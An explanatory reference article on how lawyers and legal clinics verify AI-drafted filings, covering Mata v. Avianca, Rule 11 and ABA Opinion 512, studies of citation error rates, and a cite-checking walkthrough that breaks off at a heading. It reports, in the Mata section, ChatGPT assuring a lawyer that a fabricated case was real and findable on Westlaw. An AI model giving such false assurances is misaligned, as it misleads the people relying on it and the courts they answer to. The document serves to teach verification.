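# Human verification of AI-drafted legal documents in law firms and legal clinics

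## What is human verification of an AI-drafted legal document, and who is answerable for it?

Human verification of an AI-drafted legal document means that a person compares each statement in the draft with the source that should support it, before the document goes to a court, an opponent or a client. For example, the reviewer opens each judgment cited in a brief, and compares the date of an eviction notice given in a form with the notice itself. Checking the legal authorities is called a cite-check, and law firms assigned it to juniors long before AI drafted briefs. The reviewer checks that the decision exists, the citation identifies the right decision, the quotation is exact, the cited page (the pincite) supports the point, and the decision is still good law.

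Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce a fluent brief or letter in minutes. Some of the content is false or has no basis in any source, but is presented as fact. This is commonly called hallucination, though some computer scientists dislike the term because it suggests a mind perceiving things. Errors of this kind include fabricated citations, which refer to court decisions that do not exist, and misrepresented authorities, which are real decisions cited for something they do not say. Misrepresented authorities are harder to find because the case turns up when the reviewer searches for it.

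The number of lawyers who work this way is uncertain because surveys disagree. *Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) puts the share of legal professionals using AI at 79% in 2025, up from 19% in 2023. The 79% figure comes from Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, by way of an April 2025 American Bar Association article, so it describes early 2025 at the latest. LawSites, a legal technology news site, reported 37% for the wider profession at about the same time, and 74% for legal aid organisations. Much of the gap between 79% and 37% is probably due to the survey questions. The lower figure is for generative AI, which writes text, while "AI" can also include search and document-sorting software that firms have had for years. The same mismatch weakens the claim that legal aid has adopted AI at twice the general rate.

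The legal aid figure comes from a survey of 112 professionals that the software company Everlaw ran in May 2025 with LawSites and two access-to-justice organisations. Of these professionals, 40% used AI at least weekly and 26% daily, for tasks including summaries, research and translation. They rated their concern about hallucinations and quality at 5.6 on a ten-point scale, just below their concern about confidentiality, at 5.8.

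### How a citation to a non-existent case comes about

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. To write, the model computes probabilities for the next token, adds a likely one to the text and repeats these steps, without consulting legal sources.

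A legal citation follows a pattern that a language model can easily continue. It has two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a reporter (a published series of decisions), a page number, a court and a year. The training text repeats the citation of a famous case so often that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. For an obscure point, no single citation dominates, but the model still produces one with parts that fit the context. It may name an airline as defendant because the question concerned an airline, and a federal appeals court because the question was one of federal law. The invented citation looks like a correct one. Training can make such inventions more likely, since a guess often scores better than an admission of ignorance.

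The best-known example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a fake decision that ChatGPT produced for a New York lawyer in 2023. Judge P. Kevin Castel examined it in detail in *Mata v. Avianca*. It named a panel of three real judges, though one of them sits on a different appeals court. Its docket number and its citation to the Federal Reporter, the series for federal appeals decisions, each belonged to another case. The fake opinion also cited some decisions that do not exist, a real Supreme Court case name with a false volume and page, and several cases with correct names and numbers that had nothing to do with the point at issue. A single generated text can thus contain both fabricated citations and misrepresented authorities, along with real names that make both seem more credible.

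The wording of the request also contributes to fabricated citations. The lawyer first asked ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing an airline. The reply supported this in general terms and cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Such requests presuppose that these decisions exist, and the text that most naturally follows them is a list of cases. Asking the chatbot afterwards whether a case is real only repeats the same process. When the lawyer asked about *Varghese*, the chatbot replied that the case existed and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases.

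In retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the user's question into a search query, runs it against a database of decisions, statutes or the firm's own documents, and adds the highest-ranking passages to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages, usually with links. This makes an outright fabricated citation less likely, since the cases in the prompt come from a real collection, and the links let the reviewer open the sources. Many general chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which works the same way but draws on a much less orderly collection.

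The model still writes the text in the same way, however, and the search can introduce new errors. It may return a decision from the wrong state, or one that a higher court has since reversed. The model may present a judge's summary of the losing side's argument as the holding of the case, or add a sentence that none of the retrieved passages supports. A 2025 Stanford study cited by Robinson and colleagues found that research tools built for lawyers still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. With such a tool, the reviewer should expect a smaller share of the errors to be nonexistent cases and a larger share to be real cases that do not support the sentence, which a quick search for the case name will not catch.

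### What there is to check, and who checks it

Court filings in which lawyers argue to a judge, such as briefs, motions, and sworn statements like affidavits, can contain errors of law or fact, so the reviewer needs both the cited authorities and the case record. Standard forms, such as an answer to an eviction claim or a request to waive court fees, contain little or no legal argument. The risks are a wrong date, a ticked box that gives up a defence, or a blank field that could have been filled from the client's papers. The reviewer checks these forms against the client's own account and documents and the form's instructions. Letters and advice combine law and fact. For example, a letter to a landlord may state the tenant's facts and a legal deadline in the same sentence.

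These documents also differ in who reads them next. A brief goes to an opponent, who has every reason to check its citations, and to a judge, who may also check them. A court clerk may check that a form is complete but cannot know that a date on it is wrong. A letter of advice goes to a client who came to the lawyer because he could not judge the law himself. Nearly all public evidence of AI errors in legal work concerns court filings, at least partly because those are the documents that people outside the office check. We therefore cannot infer that forms and letters contain fewer errors.

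In a law firm, the person who drafts with AI is often an associate (a junior lawyer) or a paralegal, and a more senior lawyer reviews and signs the draft. Large firms may add a librarian or a second associate for the cite-check. A lawyer in sole practice drafts, checks and signs alone. Legal clinics help people who cannot pay for a lawyer. Students, volunteers or staff at the clinic do most of the drafting and the first check, and one supervising lawyer may answer for the work of many of them. Some clinics and court help desks assist people without representing them, and those people sign and file the forms themselves.

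### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed legal authority for his argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023.

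LoDuca did read the document first. He testified that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and he opened none of the authorities. He was proofreading, which means checking a draft for good prose and internal consistency. Verification means checking the draft against something outside it, in this case the text of the decisions. The difference matters more with AI than it did with a tired junior, whose weak research often came with other signs of haste. A language model writes smoothly whether or not its claims have support, so the prose gives a reader little evidence of whether they are correct.

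Anyone who had tried to read the decisions would have had plenty of reason to doubt them. Castel found the legal analysis in *Varghese* to be "gibberish". The plaintiff changes partway through, the bankruptcy changes from one chapter of the code to another, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. But when Schwartz wrote the brief, he had only excerpts of the cases from ChatGPT. At some point he looked for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it, though it is unclear from his testimony whether this was before the brief or before a later affidavit. Either way, he ran the right check and got the right result, but he explained it away by supposing that the case might be unpublished or hard to access. This kind of search protects nobody unless the reviewer leaves out any case he cannot find.

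On March 15 Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the filing. In April Castel ordered copies of the decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation when it was Schwartz who was away. He then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with ChatGPT's excerpts attached as if they were the opinions. The first admission came on May 25, after Castel had ordered LoDuca to show cause why he should not be sanctioned. The two lawyers and their firm eventually conceded that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions.

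Castel fined the two lawyers and the firm $5,000 in June 2023. According to LawSites' *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023), he also ordered them to notify their client and each judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He based the sanctions on bad faith, and most of his evidence for it came from the weeks after the challenge: the false claim about a vacation, the silence, and the shifting explanations. He wrote that if the lawyers had come clean in March or April, "the record now would look quite different." *Mata* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests for fining lawyers solely because they failed to check.

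### The duty to check

The court sanctioned Schwartz and LoDuca under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs papers in civil cases in the federal trial courts. Whenever a lawyer signs, files or later relies on a paper, he certifies that, to the best of his knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", existing law supports the legal arguments or there is a serious case for changing it. A similar clause covers the facts. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending a brief after learning that it contains a false citation breaks the rule again. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, a firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, which is why Schwartz and LoDuca's firm was liable with them for the whole $5,000.

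Rule 11 does not make every legal error punishable. Castel quoted an earlier appeals decision saying that merely incorrect statements of law fall outside it, and a long-shot argument may be proper. A fabricated case is easier to classify because it is not existing law, so it cannot support an argument under current law or an argument for changing it. A misrepresented authority is harder to classify. Lawyers disagree in good faith about what decisions mean, so a court has to decide whether a lawyer's account of a decision is an aggressive interpretation or not an interpretation at all.

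In January 2024, the federal appeals court for New York helped clarify what a reasonable inquiry requires when it decided *Park v. Kim*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings* reproduces most of the relevant passage. The lawyer, Jae Lee, had filed a reply brief that cited two court decisions, one of which did not exist. When the judges asked for a copy, she could not supply it. She explained that she had searched at length for a case on her point, found none, and asked ChatGPT. The judges held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of, the legal authorities" they rely on. They could think of no other way for a lawyer to know that the law supports her argument. They referred Lee to the court's grievance panel and ordered her to give her client a copy of the decision.

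Lee had suggested that the court should warn lawyers about the new technology. The judges replied that a licensed lawyer doesn't need a special rule to know that her submissions must be accurate. Some courts have issued warnings or certification orders anyway. For example, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York permits AI but reminds filers that they must have verified all cited sources.

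Schwartz and Lee also both turned to ChatGPT after an ordinary search had failed. Schwartz's firm had a limited database, and Lee could find no case for a point she thought uncontroversial. This is a bad time to ask, because if real authority is scarce, the model has few real citations to reproduce, and the lawyer badly wants a supporting case to exist. A reviewer with little time might reasonably start with the citation that solved the drafter's hardest problem.

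Rule 11 also applies in full to litigants who represent themselves, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI-Assisted Research* (2025) reminds them. The notice compares unverified AI output to any other shoddy research. If a clinic volunteer uses AI to help someone prepare a federal court paper and that person then files it alone, the client signs and certifies it, despite being the one least able to check the law in it.

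Most legal documents never reach a federal judge, and for those the duty to verify comes from the rules of professional conduct. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules, which the states adopt in their own versions. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, its first on generative AI. The opinion is advisory and applies the existing rules. The committee reads the duty of competence as requiring some independent verification of AI output, and how much depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses a tool designed for legal work, or who only wants ideas, may need to check less, particularly if experience with the tool gives reason to trust it. The committee also said that a lawyer using AI to summarise many contracts need not reread them all after checking the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and finding them accurate.

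Lawyers have much less discretion over how much to check court papers. Under the opinion, as Robinson and colleagues quote it, duties to the tribunal require lawyers to review AI output before they submit it, including checking citations and correcting errors of law and fact. The flexible standard is sensible for other documents, but it is demanding, because lawyers can match the amount of checking to the tool only if they have some idea how often it is wrong on that sort of task. They cannot learn this from a product's label as a legal tool, or from a run of drafts in which they noticed no errors if they were not looking for them.

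Two further model rules cover work done by others. Rule 5.1 requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to have measures in place that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct throughout the firm. A lawyer who directly supervises another lawyer must also make reasonable efforts to see that the other complies with the rules. Rule 5.3 sets similar duties towards non-lawyers who work for or with a lawyer, such as paralegals and, in a clinic, generally the students and lay volunteers. Under either rule, a supervising lawyer answers for someone else's misconduct if he ordered or knowingly approved it, or if he learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. Under Opinion 512, which applies both rules to AI, managers should set clear policies on its use, and supervisors should see that staff are trained and follow those policies.

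A supervising lawyer must make a reasonable effort to supervise but does not guarantee every line a student writes. Signing a document imposes a stricter duty. LoDuca was not Schwartz's superior, and he trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years, which most offices would consider reasonable. He was still answerable for the brief because he signed it without making his own inquiry. A clinic supervisor who signs a student's motion is in the same position. She may delegate the checking, but she needs some reason to believe the student did it, and general confidence in the student is a weak reason.

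Lawyers who breach the duty are not always penalized. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation suit between a video-game journalist and an online content creator, the defendant's lawyer cited a nonexistent case called *A.M. v. City of New York*. He admitted that he had used an AI tool to find cases and had filed them without confirming that they were accurate. On October 2, 2026, Judge Margo Brodie of the federal court in Brooklyn held that he had violated Rule 11 but imposed no sanction. *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), an account of the decision by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains why she imposed none. Sanctions under the rule are discretionary and may go no further than needed to deter a repetition. The magistrate judge, a junior judge who handles much of a case before trial, had already decided that a warning was enough, and Brodie only had to decide whether that choice was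 clearly wrong or contrary to law.

She added that she did not approve of what the lawyer had done, and that the magistrate judge could well have sanctioned him for "egregious mis-citations". The outcome depended a good deal on the order in which the two judges considered the question, and it is weak evidence that courts are growing more lenient. The magistrate judge warned the lawyer that any further mis-citation would bring sanctions.

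## What errors do AI drafts contain, and how often?

In the citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993), the decision begins on page 762 and the cited passage is on page 767 (the pincite). The sentence around a citation usually includes a quotation or a statement of what the court held. An AI system can get any one of these parts wrong and the rest right.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, Princeton University, 2026) sorts these errors into five types drawn from real court filings. A single citation can contain more than one type.

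### Five ways to get a citation wrong

A non-existent citation is one that matches no decision. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist.

In a case name mismatch, a citation's name and number belong to different cases. The plaintiff's lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* as a 2019 decision of a Pennsylvania appeals court and gave a Westlaw database number for it. That number leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision of a federal trial court in New York. A reviewer who searches for the number will find a real case and has to notice that it is not the one cited.

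An incorrect pincite gives the wrong page of the right case. Clear examples from AI drafts are scarce. Liu and colleagues illustrate the error with a filing in *SASC v. School Supply Connection*, but that filing had no pincite, and the judge warned that he would disregard citations without one. The wrong page numbers they did find were human mistakes in briefs from before ChatGPT. One brief, in *Gametek v. Zynga*, cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68. A wrong page number is therefore poor evidence that a lawyer used AI. It still slows the reviewer, because when the passage is missing from the cited page, she has to search the whole opinion to find out whether it exists.

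A verbatim misquote is a passage in quotation marks that the court never wrote. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, the plaintiff quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* on the courts' "inherent power to police themselves" and to punish parties who litigate in bad faith. The quoted sentence is plausible but does not appear in the decision.

In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, the appellate lawyer Ehrlich (2026) says that invented quotations are the hardest errors to detect because they can summarise the holding correctly in the court's own style. He nearly filed a brief containing one. The brief cited the same case three times, and a short quotation appeared at the third mention. He had already checked the citation and the discussion of the holding, so he thought of the case as verified and read past the quotation. Just before he gave the brief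 to his paralegal for filing, he went back to the quotation and found that the model had made it up. It was accurate as a paraphrase, so he only had to delete the quotation marks.

The fifth type is content misrepresentation, which this reference calls a misrepresented authority. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a defamation case in Pennsylvania, the defendant's lawyer wrote that *Blackwell v. Eskin* had stressed that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The citation leads to a real decision, but the opinion does not discuss how a complaint should identify the defamatory words.

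### Errors outside the five types

The Princeton taxonomy covers citations to cases, so a draft can be free of all five types of error and still be wrong. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is not enough, because whether a decision supports a claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the forum and the procedural stage of the case.

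Overruled law is the most familiar example. Magesh, Surani and colleagues found several instances when they tested commercial legal research tools (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). When they asked Lexis+ AI about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, it gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a different, real decision that described *Casey* and was still good law. A reviewer who checked only the linked case's status would have found nothing wrong. Another answer presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on vehicle searches, as current law and cited the decision that overruled it as support.

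Some errors come with no citation to check. Westlaw's AI tool based several statements on overruled cases but didn't cite those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after it had written the text, and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad citations also removed the clue that would have led a reviewer to the error.

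Drafts can also confuse courts and jurisdictions. One answer from the Westlaw tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. A lawyer could more easily miss an accurate summary of a decision from the wrong state, which Magesh and colleagues also count as an error because the decision does not govern the question.

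Facts can change between drafts because a model asked to revise a document generates the text again instead of copying the parts that should stay the same. This can cause what Ehrlich calls factual drift, where the plaintiff becomes the defendant, or a date, a contract price or a witness's occupation changes, in a passage that nobody asked the model to change. Checking the first draft therefore doesn't verify the second. Errors can also return after they are corrected. In one of Ehrlich's cases, another AI tool had introduced the false claim that a key decision was no longer binding because the Supreme Court had agreed to review it. Ehrlich corrected this, but the model he was working with kept raising it in later sessions. He got rid of it only by starting a new chat with no access to the project's history.

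Two further kinds of error are omissions. A lawyer who asks a model for a case that stands for a proposition, and confirms that it does, may never see the decisions that go the other way. Ehrlich considers this a separate risk of narrow legal research with AI. The ABA's model rules require lawyers to disclose directly adverse decisions from the controlling jurisdiction if they know of them. A lawyer who never found the decision may not have broken that rule, but the opponent can still find it.

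Drafts can also leave out part of the law or the facts they describe. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal AI agents, has categories for ignored exceptions, misstated elements of a rule and wrong legal consequences. A draft that states a general rule accurately but omits its exception can mislead the client. In the Stanford test, Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* when describing a Missouri law that made unauthorised camping on state land a crime, but left out that the court in *Byrd* had struck the law down. Summaries of evidence have the same weakness. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a way of checking summaries of witness testimony that flags both omissions and unsupported claims for the reviewer. Unlike an unsupported claim, an omission doesn't appear in the summary, so the reviewer has to go back to the testimony to find it.

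### The Princeton drafting experiment

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT makes citation errors when it drafts. They collected court filings that contained AI errors and worked backwards to 92 prompts that could have produced those filings. One is a request for an objection, with relevant supporting cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a plaintiff should not be excused from court fees. It includes the plaintiff's finances and her reasons for objecting.

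The researchers gave the same prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so these are models that people without lawyers, and many lawyers, would probably have used. The resulting documents contained more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers checked them against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions that a non-profit runs. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the name did not match the reporter reference. For example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" counted as an error because that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

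By this measure, the early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of their citations wrong. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, got 1.23% wrong. But GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong, more than five times the GPT-4o rate and a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001). This is good evidence that newer models don't always make fewer citation errors, at least among the free models. The experiment does not explain the increase.

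These rates are a lower bound because they include only the first two types of error. A citation to a real, correctly named case counted as correct even if the case did not say what the model cited it for, the quotation was invented, or the page number was wrong. For GPT-5.1, the true share of faulty citations in these documents is at least 6.57% and probably a good deal higher.

The rate of fabricated citations in other legal drafting could be lower than 6.57%. The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, and they may include more points with little real authority than an ordinary caseload does. Law firms can also pay for stronger models than the free default, and OpenAI has released newer ones since. I expect a careful firm's rate to be lower, but we cannot determine how much lower from this experiment.

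Newer models put more citations into each document, which makes at least one false citation more likely at any given error rate. If a brief has 20 citations and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one false citation is about 22% at an error rate of 1.23% and about 74% at 6.57%. With 40 citations, the chances rise to about 39% and 93%. Real errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would leave more of the others clean. The reviewer of a 40-citation brief would still have twice as many cited decisions to open.

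Newer models also cite less-known cases. Half of the cases that the GPT-3.5 models cited had more than 500 citations from other sources, so these were mostly landmarks that a lawyer in the field might recognise. The median for one GPT-4o model was 105. More specific cases can make a better argument, but a reviewer is less likely to know them and free databases are less likely to hold them. When Liu and colleagues collected federal appellate briefs from before 2022 for another part of their study, CourtListener had no match for about 10% of the distinct citations, and most of the unmatched ones used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Obscure cases alone do not explain GPT-5.1's higher error rate, since the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and made the fewest errors.

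Gaps in a database can also distort the measured error rate. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked the statutes cited in 400 AI answers to questions on Ukrainian law against two versions of the same database. With the smaller version, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be fabricated, compared with 0.1% to 1.1% with the larger one. All 54 citations that the smaller version had flagged named real provisions. Liu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by also using Westlaw, but error rates based on a single free database deserve suspicion.

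### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have long presented them as a solution to fabricated citations. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues, at Stanford and Yale, tested such claims in spring 2024 and published the final paper in 2025. They wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not later select only those that made the tools look bad. The set consisted of 80 general research questions, 70 on points that vary by place or time, 30 simple factual questions and 22 based on a false premise.

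The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and to GPT-4 without a legal database. They then checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted a correct answer without a source as incomplete.

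Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and the Westlaw tool on about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the questions. Ask Practical Law AI matched its low error rate partly because it answered less, with more than 60% of its responses incomplete. The Westlaw tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to include something false.

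The paper sets out ten of the Westlaw errors in detail. Nine misstate real decisions, and the other is an invented paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. For example, the tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*, a case on repaying fraudulent loans. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the judge described a policy of the defendant's, and the tool attributed it to the court. These ten are selected examples, so they do not show how common each type of error is, but they are consistent with software that retrieves real cases and then misreads them.

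These results are dated. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and all these products have had more than two years to change. A short search in October 2026 found no later independent test of them. At least one recent case suggests that the problem persists. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court considered filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for legal propositions without confirming them.

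### Measurements from 2026

The same search found no study that counted errors in complete legal drafts written by models released in 2026. Existing studies measure narrower tasks, use older models, or mix law with other subjects.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight researcher-built retrieval systems that used models as recent as GPT-5. The questions concerned the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code in French. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support. Most of these answers contained only one.

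Error rates also depend heavily on what one counts. On the GDPR questions, one of the GPT-5 systems got only 1.5% of its claims wrong, but its answers contained 18 claims on average, and 20% of the answers had at least one error. Similarly, the Princeton experiment's 6.57% is a share of citations and the Stanford test's 17% to 33% is a share of answers, so comparing them doesn't show that free ChatGPT is safer than Westlaw.

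Systems had particular trouble with questions that contained a false premise. One question was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. When a legal expert wrote a new set of questions, the same GPT-5 system gave faulty answers to 31% of those with a false premise about the GDPR. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, had found accuracy highest on false-premise questions, but they accepted responses that only reported finding no relevant sources. Both sets of these questions were small. False premises matter in practice because a lawyer who asks for authority supporting a weak argument is also asking the model to accept a premise.

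Demir tested a similar situation with models on sale in October 2026. Each question was an excerpt from a US court opinion with a blank where the judge had described the holding of a cited case. The model had to choose the missing description from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right description with one from another case, so the correct choice was "none". The six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% of these questions, and GPT-6 Luna did so in 67%. Answering multiple-choice questions differs from drafting, and Demir ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, so they might do better with more. Still, the results suggest that newer models tend to supply an authority when none fits, as earlier ones did.

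Two other benchmarks give rough indications. In *HalluHard* (2026), which uses 950 long conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and more than 30% of the time with it. The questions are deliberately difficult, and the figures are averages over all four subjects. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), 66.9% of references to court precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. Japanese exam answers differ greatly from American briefs, but the gap suggests that case citations need more attention than statutory ones. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reports that error rates also vary with the court's level and location, the year of the decision and the prominence of the case.

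### What the mix of errors means for a reviewer

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database search can reveal a non-existent case or a mismatched name. The reviewer needs to check the opinion itself to find a wrong page, a false quotation or a misrepresented holding. The errors that take longer to find are also generally more likely to affect the result.

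A fabricated case can ruin a lawyer's reputation, but it is unlikely to decide the lawsuit, because an opponent who looks for it will find nothing and tell the judge. Avianca's lawyers exposed the brief in *Mata* this way. Misrepresenting a real authority is more dangerous, because opponents and judges who look it up will find a case on a related subject and, if they are busy, may stop there. The judge may then apply a rule that no court has adopted. Liu and colleagues consider this the type of error most likely to distort legal outcomes. A public tracker that Demir cites records misused real authorities in 933 of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. The true share may be higher, because courts are more likely to notice a case that does not exist.

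Other errors are hard to find but do relatively little harm. Ehrlich's invented quotation would have embarrassed him, but it described the law correctly. A pincite that is one page off wastes a few minutes. A reviewer who is short of time should therefore give the closest reading to the holdings the argument depends on, rather than just starting with the errors that are easiest to find or assuming that the hardest to find are the worst.

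If the draft leaves out an exception or a decision for the other side, the reviewer will not find it by checking the draft's citations. She has to do her own research.

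## How is a court filing checked, step by step?

In a cite-check, reviewers run the quick tests before the slow ones so that they don't spend time comparing quotations with a decision that does not exist. Diaz, in *Checklists and Workflows for AI-Assisted Legal Research*, divides verification into checking that the source exists, that its content matches the AI tool's description, and that it is still good law. For a court filing, reviewers also need to compare the facts with the evidence and look for anything the draft left out.

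Courts generally let lawyers decide how to check a filing and judge the signed document. Three federal appeals judges explained what they expect in *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a Ninth Circuit order disciplining two immigration lawyers, Mike Sethi and William Rounds. Law graduates without a licence had written their firm's briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cited cases. The judges held that a lawyer must at least ask whether the cases and quotations are real and whether each case discusses the issue at hand, and added that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason".

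### An invented paragraph

The paragraph below, its client and his hearing are invented. Its four citations come from the *LNU* briefs, so most of the answers come from the judges' findings. The client, Mr. K., applied for asylum in 2021 and lost. An adverse credibility finding is a decision that the applicant is not telling the truth. CAT is the Convention Against Torture, which can protect people who do not get asylum.

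> The immigration judge disbelieved Mr. K. because he once named the wrong district. A minor inconsistency about where persecution took place "cannot form the basis of an adverse credibility finding." *Bandari v. INS*, 227 F.3d 1160, 1167 (9th Cir. 2000). A translation error cannot support such a finding either. *Singh v. Gonzales*, 491 F.3d 1090, 1096–97 (9th Cir. 2007). Mr. K. corrected himself at once. Transcript at 42. Country reports also support his fear, though they do not name him. *Eduardo v. Garland*, 28 F.4th 742 (9th Cir. 2022). Even if the finding stands, "[a]n adverse credibility determination is not necessarily a death knell to CAT protection." *Kamalthas v. INS*, 251 F.3d 1279, 1284 (9th Cir. 2001).

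### List every authority, quotation and fact

The reviewer starts with the draft alone and lists every authority, quotation and statement of fact. Each use of a case gets its own line, since a draft can describe a decision correctly on one page and misquote it on the next. The list is complete when every sentence that states law or fact has a line, even if it has no citation. The list shows which statements have no cited support, but not whether the others are true.

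The invented paragraph contains four cases, two quotations and three factual claims: the judge's reason for disbelieving Mr. K., his immediate correction, and the content of the country reports. Only the correction has a reference to the record (the evidence and papers before the court).

### Confirm that the case exists

The reviewer looks up each case in a case law database. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommends searching for the case name alone, then for the citation without the names. The case passes when the reviewer finds the opinion itself. A mention in another brief or AI answer is not enough, since either may repeat the same fabrication. This step detects only fabricated cases.

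*Bandari*, *Singh* and *Kamalthas* pass the check, but *Eduardo v. Garland* does not exist. Every free database has gaps, so one empty search could not have established this. The reviewer can try a second database, open the printed reporter at the given volume and page, or ask the clerk of the court named in the citation. If she still can't find the case, she removes it from the filing.

She should not replace a nonexistent case with a real one that has a similar name. Sethi asked the court to read "Eduardo" as *Udo v. Garland*, and Rounds defended the swap. But *Udo* mentions country reports only once, to distinguish an earlier case in which they had "little probative value". A replacement is a new citation and has to go through every step from the beginning. Robinson and colleagues describe how a large firm in *Lacey v. State Farm* sent the court a corrected brief that still contained about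 six AI errors.

The American Association of Law Libraries' *Best Practices for Using AI in Legal Research* (2026), a guide for non-lawyers, directs readers to official websites for the current text of statutes and rules. Duke Law Library's *This Citation Does Not Exist* (2023) suggests WorldCat (a combined library catalogue) and Google Books for checking books.

### Match the name, court, date and number

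The reviewer then compares the heading of the opinion with the citation. The citation passes if the parties, court, year, volume and first page all belong to the same decision. Several unrelated decisions are called *Singh v. Gonzales*, so a search by name can open the wrong one, and the reviewer has to use the volume and page instead. This check catches a real volume and page number attached to the wrong case name, but not a correctly cited case that is irrelevant to the argument.

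Statutes need the same comparison. Librarians at The Law Society, the solicitors' body for England and Wales, found a reference that seemed to combine the number of a UK regulation with the title of a Maltese law.

A mismatch can also be a typing error. According to the Texas librarians, these are usually small, such as a misspelt name or one wrong number. The Ninth Circuit's own order cites *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California decision, several times in volume 114 of its series and once, by mistake, in volume 336. The name and page still lead to the right case. Sethi and Rounds also blamed typing errors, claiming that "Lay v. Holder, 729 F.3d 962 (9th Cir. 2013)" should have been *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098, from 2014. The volume, page and year were all different, and the judges did not believe them.

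### Compare the quotations and open the pincite

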